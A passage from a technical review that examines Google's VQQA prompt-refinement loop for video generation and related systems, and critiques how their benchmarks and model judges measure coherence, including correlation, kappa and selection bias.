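VQQA (Video Quality Question Answering), by Yiwen Song, Tomas Pfister and Yale Song of Google, asks detailed questions about a clip, uses the answers to rewrite the prompt, and generates the clip again. It works on one clip at a time and keeps no record of other clips, whereas A²RD checks each new segment against a record of the earlier ones. CANVAS also asks questions about its pictures, but only to choose between candidates.

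### From questions to a new prompt

Three agents share the work, all running on the same vision-language model.

The question agent writes 5 to 10 questions about whether the clip follows the prompt. It then watches the clip and writes 8 to 10 more about defects, such as melting shapes or people who vanish. If the user supplies reference pictures, it adds 5 to 10 questions about each. The answer to each question is a score from 0 to 100.

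The answering agent watches the clip and gives the scores. A missing or badly broken feature gets 20 or less, and one with only minor flaws gets 61 to 80. The agent is told to use 100 "very sparingly".

The refinement agent receives the original prompt, the current prompt, the clip, the scores and the history of earlier attempts. It looks for the wording that may have caused each low score and writes a new prompt. It can add detail or rephrase, but it has to keep what the user asked for. In an example from its instructions, a red car is driving fast on a bridge and its wheels come out warped. The agent may ask for stable wheels, but it may not change the prompt to show a parked car.

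Suppose a user asks for "a dog on the left of a red bicycle shaking water from its fur". In the first clip, the dog stands on the right and barely moves. The questions and scores, which are invented here, might include these:

| On a scale of 0–100, how… | Score |
|---|---|
| clearly is a dog shown? | 95 |
| red is the bicycle? | 90 |
| clearly is the dog on the left of the bicycle? | 10 |
| clearly does the dog shake water from its fur? | 25 |
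| stable do the bicycle's wheels remain? | 85 |

The refinement agent rewrites the prompt to raise the two low scores without changing the bicycle. The new prompt might be: "A wide shot of a wet brown dog on the left side of the picture and a red bicycle parked on the right. The dog twists its body rapidly from side to side, and drops of water fly off its fur." If the dog then appears on the left but still hardly moves, the next rewrite can focus on the shaking.

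One run in *VQQA* began with a request for a time-lapse of a flower bud opening into a full flower. The first clip was almost a still picture of a closed bud and scored 5 for blooming. The agent kept the word "blooming" and added a description of petals that separate and unfurl. The picture improved, but the bud stayed closed. The agent then guessed that its phrase "smooth, continuous motion" had kept the clip too calm, and asked for a green bud that "rapidly bursts open" to reveal yellow and orange petals. The third clip received a perfect overall score.

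The agent's explanation for the failure may be wrong, because each attempt also starts from fresh noise and the third clip might have succeeded partly by luck. Luck may also have helped correct the dog's position. If a generator places objects on the left or right at random, about half of new attempts will fix the position regardless of the prompt.

### Optimization through text

The researchers describe the task as a search for the best prompt:

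p* = argmaxₚ g(M(p, C), p, C)

M is the video generator, C stands for any reference pictures, and g is the true quality of the clip, as a human or a benchmark would judge it. VQQA can't measure g while it is running, so it relies on its own scores and on a written critique R, which consists of the questions and answers. The update from one prompt to the next is

pₜ₊₁ = VLM(pₜ, Rₜ)

where VLM is the vision-language model. The researchers call the critique a "semantic gradient", by analogy with the way developers train neural networks. In training, the update is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where θ stands for the model's weights, L for its error and η for the size of the step. The gradient ∇L is a calculated quantity, and a small enough step against it reduces the error. A critique also suggests what to change, but nothing guarantees that the next clip will be better.

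*VQQA* also calls this process "test-time training", although no model's weights change. The system optimizes only the prompt, so it can work with a commercial generator that accepts text and returns video. Methods that adjust a generator's internal state or starting noise need access that companies rarely give.

Best-of-N sampling also works without that access. It generates N clips from the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, but it doesn't use what went wrong in one clip to improve the next. Similarly, a judge that gives only an overall score doesn't identify what to correct. The second flower clip's overall score of 40 was enough to reject it, but didn't show that the bud had stayed closed.

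The formula for p* compares each clip with the prompt that produced it, so the system could score well by switching to an easier prompt, such as one for a parked car. The alignment questions have the same weakness, because the question agent writes them from the current prompt. In the second round of the flower run, the agent asked whether the clip was in a macro style, which the user had never requested.

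### Choosing a clip and deciding when to stop

To close this loophole, a separate rater compares every clip with the user's original prompt and gives it one score from 0 to 100. VQQA returns the highest-scoring clip, which can be the first one.

The same scores determine when to stop. Let S*ₜ be the highest score up to round t. The system stops when either condition holds:

- S*ₜ ≥ γ, where γ is a target such as 100.
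- S*ₜ − S*ₜ₋ₖ ≤ ε, meaning that the best score has barely improved over the last k rounds. The researchers treat k = 3 as standard.

An ablation compared this rater with two other ways of choosing a clip. Always taking the last clip lowered the average score on the benchmark T2V-CompBench by 1.02 points, so the final rewrite isn't always the best one. Choosing the clip with the highest average over the detailed questions lowered it by 1.86 points, which is worse than ignoring the scores. This may be because good details can offset a major failure. The second flower clip's 15 answers average 64 because the stem, background and picture quality were good, even though the flower never opened. The questions also change from round to round, so a clip can get a higher average just because its questions were easier.

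The researchers also tried showing the refinement agent the overall score, and concluded that it distracts the agent from specific faults. The evidence for this is thin, because the average fell from 54.07 to 52.66 with Gemini 2.5 Pro but rose slightly, from 53.46 to 53.55, with Gemini 3 Pro.

### What the benchmarks test

*T2V-CompBench* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a generator can combine several things correctly in one clip. Its 1,400 prompts cover seven skills, with 200 for each. A prompt may ask for two objects with different colours, a leaf that turns from green to brown, or a certain number of dogs. A vision-language model scores four of the skills. For positions and counting, a program detects the objects in each frame. For example, it accepts that a dog is to the left of a bicycle only if the dog's centre is to the left of the bicycle's and the horizontal distance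 between the centres is greater than the vertical distance. Another program tracks points on the object and the background to score the direction of movement.

*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the VBench2 benchmark to test whether a clip makes sense as well as whether it looks good. The benchmark has 18 measures in five groups: human figures, control over the content, creativity, physics and common sense. One measure checks whether food gets smaller when someone bites it. Many of the scores come from asking a vision-language model yes-or-no questions about the clip, which resembles VQQA's method.

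### Results

Most of the tests used CogVideoX-5B, an open video generator. VQQA made at most four rewrites, which gave it up to five clips including the original. The best-of-N methods also chose from five clips. VPO is a model trained to rewrite prompts for CogVideoX without seeing the resulting clip. VQAScore and VideoScore2 are automatic scoring models. All scores are out of 100.

| Method | T2V-CompBench, CogVideoX | VBench2, CogVideoX | T2V-CompBench, Veo 3.1 |
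|---|---|---|---|
| One clip, original prompt | 41.89 | 41.98 | 55.93 |
| One clip, prompt rewritten by VPO | 48.55 | 43.34 | – |
| Best of five, chosen by VideoScore2 | 46.55 | 43.97 | 57.80 |
| Best of five, chosen by VQAScore | 48.70 | 46.95 | 59.51 |
| Best of five, chosen by Gemini 3 Pro | 47.29 | 44.76 | 59.01 |
| VQQA with GPT-4o | 51.30 | 48.18 | – |
| VQQA with Gemini 3 Pro | 53.46 | 50.41 | 61.81 |

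The *VQQA* project page gives the main gains as "+11.57%" and "+8.43%". These figures match the table, but they are differences in percentage points (53.46 − 41.89 and 50.41 − 41.98). The relative gains are about 28 and 20 percent.

The VBench2 total is an average over all 18 measures, so control over the content, which has seven of them, counts for more than a third of the total. With equal weight for each of the five groups, the gain would be 8.1 points.

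VQQA's gain on T2V-CompBench may be somewhat too high because the researchers took the baseline from the benchmark's leaderboard instead of generating new clips. On prompts about lasting attributes, such as colour, CogVideoX scores 61.64 on the leaderboard, while all four best-of-five methods score between 79 and 81, even though they choose clips in different ways. Choosing from five clips raises Veo's score in this category by only about two points, so part of CogVideoX's jump could come from different settings. Without this category, VQQA's average gain is 9.7 points.

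VQQA also had a smaller effect when the clips started from a reference picture. On VBench-I2V, a benchmark for this task, the average rose from 96.62 to 97.86, 0.23 above the best of five. The published scores cover consistency and smoothness but not the amount of motion, so a clip with almost no motion could score well.

### How much do the questions contribute?

Comparing VQQA with the best of five clips, as chosen by the same model, separates the benefit of rewriting from that of having more attempts. With Gemini 3 Pro, VQQA leads by 6.2 points on T2V-CompBench and 5.7 on VBench2, and by 2.8 with Veo. Choosing between five clips could therefore account for slightly less than half of the 11.57-point gain on T2V-CompBench. The gain from rewriting is still substantial, and it also appears in the scores for positions and counting, which come from an object detector rather than a vision-language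 model.

This doesn't show that the questions cause all of the remaining gain. VPO rewrites the prompt once without seeing the clip, and this raises the score by 6.7 points on T2V-CompBench but only 1.4 on VBench2. There is no comparison in which a model rewrites the prompt several times without feedback and a rater picks the best clip. If VQQA still did better than that, the advantage would have to come from looking at the clip.

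*VQQA* also contains no scores for VISTA, an earlier system that improves videos by comparing them in pairs, or for VideoRepair, which finds and fixes local faults. Both use feedback from the clip, so they would be closer comparisons than best-of-N. The published results don't include human ratings either.

On T2V-CompBench, VQQA stopped after an average of 1.245 rewrites with Gemini 3 Pro. For a text-only prompt, each rewrite takes five calls to the vision-language model, and rating the first clip takes one more, for an average of about seven calls. Best-of-five takes five calls but always generates five clips. It can generate them all at once, while VQQA has to wait for each clip before writing the next prompt. The main results are for four rounds, though, so the gains and the low average number of rewrites may not come from the same runs.

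### Faults the critic misses

VQQA can correct only the faults it detects. If the answering agent mistakenly gives the dog a score of 90 for being on the left, the refinement agent has no reason to change the dog's position.

The researchers measured this with a set of clips that already had written evaluations. GPT-5.2 extracted specific faults from the evaluations, and another model checked whether VQQA had found them. VQQA asked at least one question about 96.6 percent of the faults, but its answering agent gave a score below 60 for only 82.1 percent. The system missed about 18 faults in every 100, including roughly 14 that its questions covered but the answering agent scored too high.

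When the same model just listed the faults it saw, it found 70.2 percent, so specific questions appear to help. But an agent that gave low scores to everything would find every fault its questions covered. Ruling this out requires knowing how often VQQA reports a fault that isn't there, and the published precision of 99.3 percent measures only whether the questions were relevant. The list of faults also came from evaluations written by a model, Claude Sonnet 4, so faults that both models overlook don't count as missed.

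The early stopping is another reason to doubt the critic. If the system used a target of 100 and a three-round window, only a perfect score could end a run before the third rewrite. For the average to be as low as 1.245 rewrites, at least 58 percent of runs must have ended this way. The final clips averaged 53 on the benchmark. The two scales aren't equivalent, but the rater's scores were probably too high. Unlike the answering agent, the rater isn't instructed to use 100 sparingly.

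### What rewording can't change

A better prompt helps when the generator can produce the right clip but misinterprets the original prompt. The scores for separate skills suggest where this happens.

| Skill | CogVideoX, one clip | CogVideoX, best of five | CogVideoX, VQQA | Veo, one clip | Veo, best of five | Veo, VQQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting attributes | 61.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
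| Changing attributes | 2.2 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 25.7 | 27.6 | 26.4 |
| Positions | 51.7 | 58.4 | 66.0 | 59.8 | 63.0 | 65.7 |
| Direction of movement | 26.6 | 28.6 | 27.7 | 51.2 | 55.6 | 59.7 |
| Actions | 53.3 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 71.8 | 73.6 | 74.3 |
| Interactions | 60.7 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 62.9 | 65.3 | 68.0 |
| Counting | 37.1 | 43.4 | 50.9 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

*Gemini 3 Pro chose the best of five clips and ran VQQA.*

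Rewriting helps with positions, actions and counting in both generators. It raises Veo's score for direction of movement by 8.5 points but CogVideoX's by only 1.1, less than CogVideoX gains from choosing between five clips. Sun and colleagues found that most generators hardly respond to phrases such as "sail to the left". Veo responds to them more often, so a clearer request can help it more.

Changes over time are the hardest category for both generators. VQQA more than triples CogVideoX's score in this category, but only to 7.9 out of 100, so the successful flower run isn't typical.

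The VBench2 results follow a similar pattern. With Gemini 3 Pro, the physics score rises by 15.7 points and creativity by 11.9, compared with 4.0 for common sense and 1.1 for human figures. Zheng and colleagues had already seen something similar when they compared generators with different prompt-rewriting tools. Detailed prompts seemed to help with physics, since they can describe, for example, what should happen when ice melts. They had no consistent effect on human figures, camera movement, geometry or common sense, and the team concluded that these probably depend more on a model's training data and design.

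The researchers acknowledge that VQQA can't repair basic weaknesses in a generator or produce concepts the generator has never learned, and that the vision-language model may report faults that don't exist. They expect better models to reduce these problems.

### From one clip to a long video

*VQQA* does not test long video, although Google Research includes it among the papers behind its long-form system. The text-only CogVideoX clips have 41 frames, or about five seconds at that model's usual frame rate. The closest test to storytelling is a VBench2 measure that uses prompts of more than 150 words, such as a plot in four acts. None of the four generators that Zheng and colleagues tested scored above 12.5 percent on it, which they attribute partly to the clips being 10 seconds or shorter. *VQQA* combines this measure with six others, so the method's effect on plots is unknown.

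The method could still be useful within a longer production. Co-Director checks its storyline and keyframes but never regenerates a faulty clip, and VQQA could add that step. Given a reference picture of Ines, VQQA could check whether her scarf is still green. But it couldn't detect that her cake had lost a slice since the previous shot unless the prompt or a picture contained that information.

Correcting clips separately could also make a film less coherent. The rewrites often add details that the user didn't specify, such as the yellow and orange petals. "Coach motivates athlete during a tough workout" became a scene with a muscular athlete outdoors, and a request for the fading blue paint on a house became a prompt for a wooden wall that didn't mention the house. These changes do little harm in a single clip, but in a film, one rewrite might move the workout outdoors while the next shot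 remained in a gym. Both clips could match their original prompts perfectly, so the rater would have no reason to reject either. To avoid this, a production system would have to pass each added detail on to the other shots or check every rewrite against a shared record like those in CANVAS and A²RD.

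## Whether the scores measure coherence

The results for all four methods depend largely on model judges, and the argument is much the same each time. People and the judge rate a sample of outputs, and their ratings agree. The judge then scores the new system higher than its rivals, and the conclusion is that the new system makes more coherent videos.

This works only if the people and the judge were rating coherence and not some other quality. They must also still agree on videos that a model has helped choose or correct, as happens in each system. A judge that is accurate on ordinary videos may be less accurate on videos that a similar judge has already selected.

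### What agreement statistics measure

Pearson's correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half unexplained. Because r ignores constant differences, a judge that scores every video exactly 20 points lower than people do still has a perfect correlation with them.

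Kappa measures how often raters choose the same category, with a correction for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and can count ratings that are close but not identical as partial agreement.

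Correcting for chance agreement matters most when errors are rare. In the ten-minute A²RD videos, the judge found obvious errors in roughly a tenth of the segments, and the researchers agreed with 80 percent of the decisions they checked. Two raters who each flagged a tenth of the segments at random would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), for a kappa of zero. The researchers may have checked a sample with more errors, which would make 80 percent a better result, but the percentage alone doesn't show how good the judge is.

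### Co-Director's judge against human raters

The validation study in *Co-Director* used 50 scenarios. Five people rated each video from 1 to 5 on the benchmark's four measures. The table first shows how closely individual human raters and the judge correlate with the average human rating. It then gives the average gap, in points, between two raters.

| Measure | Correlation, human rater | Correlation, judge | Gap, two people | Gap, judge and person |
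|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product and logo | 0.733 | 0.601 | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| Fit with customers | 0.751 | 0.647 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Marketing appeal | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Visual quality | 0.705 | 0.345 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the judge is a reliable proxy for people and comes close to the "ceiling" of human agreement. This is fair for fit with customers, where the judge accounts for 42 percent of the variation in the average human rating and a single person accounts for 56 percent, but not for visual quality, where the figures are 12 and 50 percent.

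One person's rating includes that person's own tastes and lapses of attention, which largely cancel out in an average of five. A judge that captured what the raters had in common could therefore come closer to that average than any one of them, so their agreement isn't really a ceiling either. A judge that only matched human agreement would be about as useful as one extra rater.

The alpha values for visual quality look closer, at 0.469 with the judge and 0.578 without it, but Song and colleagues calculated alpha over the full pool of raters. If that pool was the five people plus the judge, ten of the 15 pairs consist of two people, and their agreement hides much of the judge's disagreement with them.

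Song and colleagues attribute the low correlation for visual quality to how people watch video. At normal speed, a viewer may hardly notice an object that melts for a few frames, but the model examines the frames and deducts points. They describe the score as a strict check on physical quality that doesn't directly reflect human perception.

This may be part of the reason, but a stricter judge lowers the correlation only if it deducts points from different videos than people do. If brief glitches cause the difference, the score partly measures faults that viewers don't mind, and a system can raise its score without making its videos look better to them.

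Another possible cause is the judge's instructions for scoring visual quality, which cover lighting as well as glitches. They tell the judge to reward "god rays", golden-hour light and dramatic depth, and to penalize flat or high-key (bright, with few shadows) lighting. But high-key lighting is the defining feature of Clarity/Energy, one of the four aesthetics in Co-Director's search. An ad could therefore lose points for the look Co-Director chose for it, while human raters might like that look.

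### Where people and the judge rank systems differently

Correlations over individual videos don't show whether the judge can compare systems, which is its main purpose in a benchmark. The next table compares the average scores for the five rival systems that people also rated. One point on the five-point scale counts as 25 points out of 100.

| System | Judge (0–100) | People (1–5) | Co-Director's lead, judge | Co-Director's lead, people |
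|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 63.6 | 3.71 | 17.8 | 6 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 58.4 | 3.59 | 23.0 | 9 |
| Wan 2.6 | 65.0 | 3.48 | 16.4 | 12 |
| MovieAgent | 65.3 | 3.22 | 16.1 | 19 |
| AniMaker | 62.2 | 3.07 | 19.2 | 22 |

People and the judge both rank Co-Director first, but they disagree about the order of the other five systems. Among those five, the judge ranks MovieAgent highest and Kling lowest, while people rank MovieAgent fourth and Kling second. The rank correlation is −0.2. Five systems are too few to show that the true correlation is negative, and the judge's averages cover 200 scenarios while the human ratings cover 50. Still, a reliable proxy should agree more closely with human ratings.

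People rated both older multi-agent systems lower than all three generators that received the brief directly. The difference is largest for visual quality, where people gave Veo 3.32, AniMaker 2.50 and MovieAgent 2.31. AniMaker and MovieAgent also made their clips with Veo, so something between the brief and the finished ad made Veo's footage look worse to people. The judge, however, scored both systems slightly above Veo.

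Badly matched joins between clips could explain it. If so, the judge missed the kind of fault that a test of coherence should detect. But poor keyframes or unnatural motion would have a similar effect, and the published ratings don't show which is the cause.

Only the judge's scores support the smaller differences inside Co-Director, including the gains of 1.7 points from the warm start and 2.6 points from the separate rewards. Because the judge can be this wrong about MovieAgent and Kling, its scores aren't a safe basis for conclusions about differences of around two points.

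The judge that scores videos during a Co-Director run has a coherence criterion, which the benchmark lacks. That criterion covers whether the story flows and is easy to follow. Another criterion includes whether people and objects keep their identity. The human study doesn't cover this judge's instructions, so its correlations provide no direct evidence about either criterion.

### ContinuityEval and the figure of 0.74

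ContinuityEval, the measure introduced in *CANVAS*, is more relevant because it compares characters, backgrounds and props between shots. The main text reports "strong agreement with human judgments" and gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74, but according to the appendix, this is the agreement among three human annotators. It shows that experienced people can apply the scoring rules consistently, but it doesn't measure whether the model agrees with them.

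The figures for the model are correlations with those annotators' scores:

| Judge | Backgrounds | Characters | Props |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

These are higher than most of the correlations for Co-Director's judge, and they concern the right subject. But the sample was small, with 100 pairs of frames according to the text and 50 according to the table. With 50 independent pairs, a measured correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.8. The pairs came from ViStoryBench and ST-Bench, so the validation leaves out HardContinuityBench, the hardest of the three test sets.

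The annotators also used the same scoring rules as the model, so their agreement with it shows that the model applies the rules much as people do, but not that the rules are right. A person who applied the prop formula to the museum story would miss the reappearing artifact just as the model does, and the error wouldn't show up as a disagreement.

A consistency score measures resemblance, so it is useful only alongside a measure of whether the required events happened. In a ViStoryBench-Lite table reproduced in *CANVAS*, the deliberately crude "Copy-Paste Baseline" scores 0.993 for keeping characters consistent between images and 0.911 for matching the reference characters, compared with 0.71 and 0.61 for CANVAS. It also beats every other method in the table at showing the right number of characters. But it scores only 1.28 for following the story, against 3.60 for CANVAS, and has one of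 the lowest scores for variety.

Planting errors in a film would test a judge more directly. A researcher could take a finished film about Ines, replace one shot with a version in which her scarf is turquoise, and check whether the score falls. They could also include a shot where she takes off the scarf as the script requires, and check that the score stays the same. The researcher would know the right answers in advance, so the test wouldn't depend on agreement between raters.

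### When the judge also helps to make the video

In Co-Director, Gemini 3 Pro writes the storylines, critiques them and the keyframes, supplies the rewards for the search, picks the best video and then scores it for the benchmark. Using the same model to guide the generation and score the result can raise the scores.

Gemini, as the judge, may give higher scores to ads in its own style. If it tends to write ads that open with a tense close-up and end in golden light, it may also rate such ads highly. MovieAgent and AniMaker both worked from scripts by Gemini 3 Pro, and the judge ranked both higher than people did. That result fits this explanation, and it also fits the simpler one that the judge assesses a script's content well but misses flaws in the pictures.

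Selection also inflates scores, even if the model has no preference for its own work. Suppose the judge's score J is the true quality Q plus an error e that has nothing to do with quality:

J = Q + e

The video with the highest J is likely to have both a high Q and a high e. If r is the correlation between J and Q, and the scores follow bell curves, a video that scores d points above average is on average only r² × d points better. If picking the highest-scoring of several videos raises the score by 10 points, the expected improvement in quality is 4.2 points when r is 0.647, the judge's correlation for fit with customers, and 1.2 points when r is 0.345, its correlation for visual quality.

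This example exaggerates the problem for Co-Director because it assumes that the same errors affect both the selection and the final score. Co-Director gives Gemini different instructions for the two tasks, but both cover glitches, physical plausibility and whether the setting suits the customers' location, so some of the errors will carry over. The measured correlations are also somewhat too low, because an average of five human ratings only approximates true quality.

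The researchers have several answers to the charge of circularity:

- **Rivals built on the same models.** MovieAgent and AniMaker used Gemini's scripts and Veo's footage, and all the systems compared in *CANVAS* used the same Gemini image model. A judge's liking for Google's pictures should therefore help them all. But this doesn't correct for selection, because the rivals, apart from random search, didn't choose their results with a judge like the one in the benchmark.
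- **A second judge.** CANVAS also came first with GPT-5 as the judge, which makes a quirk of Gemini an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out faults that both models miss or flaws in the scoring rules, which were the same for both. *Co-Director* has no comparable results from a judge outside Google.
- **Human ratings.** These are the strongest answer, because people's errors are unlikely to match Gemini's. But they cover only short ads, storyboards and one-minute videos, and there are none for VQQA.

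Selection can't explain CANVAS's lead for backgrounds, which barely changed without it, but it may have inflated the lead for characters.

### A reward learned from viewers

Observing what viewers do is one way to avoid this circularity. In *AgenticGen*, Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an advertising system for ByteDance on data from TikTok. A vision-language model chooses from more than a dozen creative strategies, such as changing the music or generating new footage. It then writes detailed instructions for a video generator and editing tools.

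To collect the data, the researchers attached 12 generated videos to each product and showed users one of them at random. This bypassed TikTok's usual ranking, which would have shown some videos far more often than others. They used a video for training only after at least 1,000 showings. From a million pairs, each containing the best and worst performer in a group, they trained a reward model that gives each video a score R. The probability that video A does better than video B is then

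P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

On new pairs, the model picked the better performer 60.85 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Bu and colleagues attribute this moderate result partly to missing information about the users, such as their past behaviour. Random variation in the clicks probably matters too. If 12 videos each had a true click rate of 2 percent and 1,000 showings, the highest measured rate would typically be about 2.7 percent and the lowest about 1.3 by chance alone.

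Bu and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, to judge quality as people do, using pairs of videos on which three annotators had all agreed. Training raised its agreement with the annotators on new pairs from 55.4 to 69.5 percent, so it still got about three in ten wrong, even though people found these cases clear. It correctly predicted which video did better on TikTok only 53.3 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is a small model, so Gemini 3 Pro may well be more accurate, but a model that better matches human judgments of quality wouldn't necessarily be better at predicting which videos people click on.

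The researchers then trained the system with each reward separately and with both together. The table shows how often each reward model rated the new videos above those from the system's first version.

| Reward used in training | Wins by the click-based model | Wins by the quality model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Human quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

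Optimizing for one judge produced a clear gain with that judge and almost none with the other. A higher score from the judge used in training is therefore weak evidence of improvement in anything else. The gap doesn't prove that the system exploited errors in its judge, since quality and clicks are different goals. These win rates are also circular, because the reward models that trained the system scored the results.

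The test on TikTok users wasn't circular in this way. The trained system raised the click-through rate by 2.72 percent over its first version, and the conversion rate, which is how often viewers go on to take the action the advertiser wants, by 2.63 percent. These are relative gains, so a click-through rate of 2 percent would become about 2.05 percent. The value of conversions to advertisers, weighted by their bids, rose by 9.61 percent. The higher click-through and conversion rates together would account for a rise of only about 5.4 percent. Bu and colleagues suggest that the value rose further because products with higher bids often had better source material.

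The published results have no margins of error, and the comparison was with AgenticGen's earlier version, so it doesn't show whether AgenticGen makes better ads than Co-Director. Unlike a judge, though, it can measure whether a change in the videos altered the behaviour of people who had no part in making or rating them. Co-Director's score for marketing appeal only predicts such behaviour, and *Co-Director* doesn't test the prediction on an audience.

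Clicks are a poor measure of coherence. A viewer may click after two seconds, before the second shot has begun. A video with glitches or a misleading promise can also get many clicks, which is why Bu and colleagues added the quality reward. If an incoherent ad got fewer clicks, the click count wouldn't show which shot caused the drop.

A model judge can compare every shot with the earlier ones, point out the turquoise scarf and suggest a correction before anyone sees the film. It can also assess stories that aren't advertisements. For long stories, watch time might be a more useful behavioural measure than clicks, although viewers also stop watching coherent films that bore them.

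### Four methods tested separately

Google Research describes the work as a unified framework, but the published experiments evaluate four separate systems. Neither *Co-Director* nor *CANVAS* tests those two systems together, or either one with A²RD or VQQA. Do and colleagues compare A²RD only with systems outside these four, and the VQQA tests use clips from ordinary video generators.

The results can't simply be added together, because the tests cover different kinds of output. ViStoryBench-Lite is the only benchmark shared by two of the methods, Co-Director and CANVAS, and both were tested on it with still images. The methods also overlap. CANVAS and A²RD both plan ahead for locations that will reappear and store reference pictures, so a system that used both might gain little more than a system that used one.

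Some of the steps would also conflict unless the combined system were designed to prevent it. If Co-Director's joint check replaced the third keyframe, CANVAS's memory would still contain pictures from the rejected version, and every later keyframe might need redrawing. A test of the combined system would have to show that it handles such cases and that it beats each method used alone with the same number of attempts.

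A combination would also make the accuracy of the judges more important. Suppose a storyboard check and a video check each miss 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, only 4 percent of errors get past both. If the same vision-language model runs both checks and tends to miss the same errors, up to 20 percent get past both, and a benchmark scored by that model would miss them too.

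## Directing existing generators or training new ones

Google's four systems leave the video generator unchanged and try to make its clips fit together by controlling the prompts and pictures it receives. Researchers call this approach training-free. Other teams train the generator to take earlier shots into account. Phenaki, a Google model from 2022, pursued the same goal before either approach and turned a series of prompts into a video several minutes long.

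In *StoryMem*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write the options as probabilities. The shot descriptions are t₁ to t_N, and the finished shots are v₁ to v_N.

- In joint generation, one model makes all the shots at once: p(v₁, …, v_N | t₁, …, t_N).
- In a keyframe pipeline, an image model draws all the keyframes k₁ to k_N, and the generator then animates each one separately: p(k₁, …, k_N | t₁, …, t_N) × ∏ᵢ p(vᵢ | tᵢ, kᵢ).
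- With a memory m, the generator makes one shot at a time from its description and a summary of the earlier shots: ∏ᵢ p(vᵢ | tᵢ, mᵢ₋₁).

Co-Director and CANVAS use keyframe pipelines, in which the generator makes each shot from one picture and a description. A detail from the second shot can reach the fifth only through those. A²RD keeps a memory outside the generator, which still receives only a prompt and one or two frames. Giving the memory to the generator directly usually requires training.

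### Three systems that direct a generator

MovieAgent, AniMaker and ViMax all plan with language models and use an existing generator to produce the footage. In *ViMax*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) describe MovieAgent as having language models act as director, screenwriter, storyboard artist and location manager. The models start from a script and a set of characters and work down from scenes to camera positions. AniMaker makes animated stories from text alone. It generates several candidates for each clip, using a search modelled on the tree search in game-playing programs, and selects those that best fit the rest of the story.

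ViMax can start from a single sentence, a screenplay or a whole novel. It divides the story into events, the events into scenes and the scenes into shots. Each division loses detail, so the system also searches the original text for passages relevant to the part it is planning.

ViMax assigns the shots in a scene to cameras and builds a graph linking cameras whose views must match. To get a second view of a room, it has the generator produce a video of the camera moving from the first position to the second, then takes the new view from that video. This works only if the generator keeps the room consistent during the move. ViMax generates two candidates for each keyframe, and a vision-language model picks one.

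Huang and colleagues tested the system on 35 stories of 8 to 16 shots. The scripts call for shots of five to eight seconds, so the longest videos last about two minutes. A model called ViCLIP converted each shot into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of shots in a story.

| Generator | Alone | With MovieAgent | With AniMaker | With ViMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
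| Veo 3.1 | 0.501 | 0.472 | 0.517 | 0.557 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.427 | – | – | 0.532 |

*Hollywood Town* (2025), which presents another multi-agent system, argues that success depends less on any single model than on how the agents work together. The table partly supports this. Adding ViMax to Wan raises the score by 0.105, while replacing Wan with Veo inside ViMax adds only 0.025. But coordination can also make results worse. MovieAgent scores below plain Veo in the table, and people in the *Co-Director* study preferred Veo's ads to MovieAgent's.

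The camera graph adds little consistency. The full ViMax system scores 0.557, while a simpler version that gives each shot the character portraits and the first frame of the previous shot scores 0.551. With no links between shots, the score drops to 0.509. The graph's main benefit is speed, because unconnected cameras can run in parallel, which halves the time.

Small differences on this benchmark may be unreliable. Choosing the best of three keyframes instead of two lowers the score from 0.557 to 0.504, which is below the score without any selection (about 0.536). Huang and colleagues suggest that extra candidates make the selection noisier. Alternatively, the score may vary considerably from run to run, in which case a lead of 0.03 could be due to chance.

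### Generating every shot in one pass

*HoloCine* (2025) presents a model that generates a whole scene at once. Its developers adapted the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, using 128 Nvidia H800 processors and 400,000 multi-shot samples from films and television series. Each sample lasts up to 60 seconds and contains at most 13 shots.

The developers changed attention in two ways. First, the patches of each shot can use only the general description of the scene and that shot's own description. This lets the model determine what to show and where to cut. In tests on a smaller version, removing the restriction lowered the score for accurate cuts from 0.97 to 0.63, and the video tended to stay on its opening view.

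Second, patches compare fully with others in the same shot, but with only a short summary of each other shot, normally its first frame. If a video has N shots of length L and each summary has length S, the number of comparisons falls from (N × L)² to about

N × (L² + L × N × S)

Suppose a video has 12 shots, each with 20 compressed frames, one of which serves as the summary. Full attention makes (12 × 20)² = 57,600 comparisons between frames, while HoloCine's pattern makes 12 × (400 + 240) = 7,680. With this pattern, the smaller version of HoloCine scored 0.7225 for consistency, almost the same as the 0.7231 it scored with full attention. Without the summaries, the score fell to 0.6761, and an old man's appearance changed drastically from shot to shot.

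In one example, a blue magnet in the background of the first shot reappears in the same place in the fifth, after a shot of something else, even though it isn't important to the prompt. This is the best argument for joint generation. CANVAS could also preserve the magnet if its stored picture of the room showed it clearly and the image model copied it. But a written plan would probably leave it out, and an image model can easily lose a small background object when it redraws a room.

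HoloCine has the opposite problem in another example. The first shot contains an empty glass, someone pours water into it in the second, and it is empty again in the third. The model kept the glass consistent with its first appearance but didn't carry over the change from the second shot. A plan like the one in CANVAS would list the glass as full in the third shot, and the prompt could include that detail.

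### Giving the generator a memory

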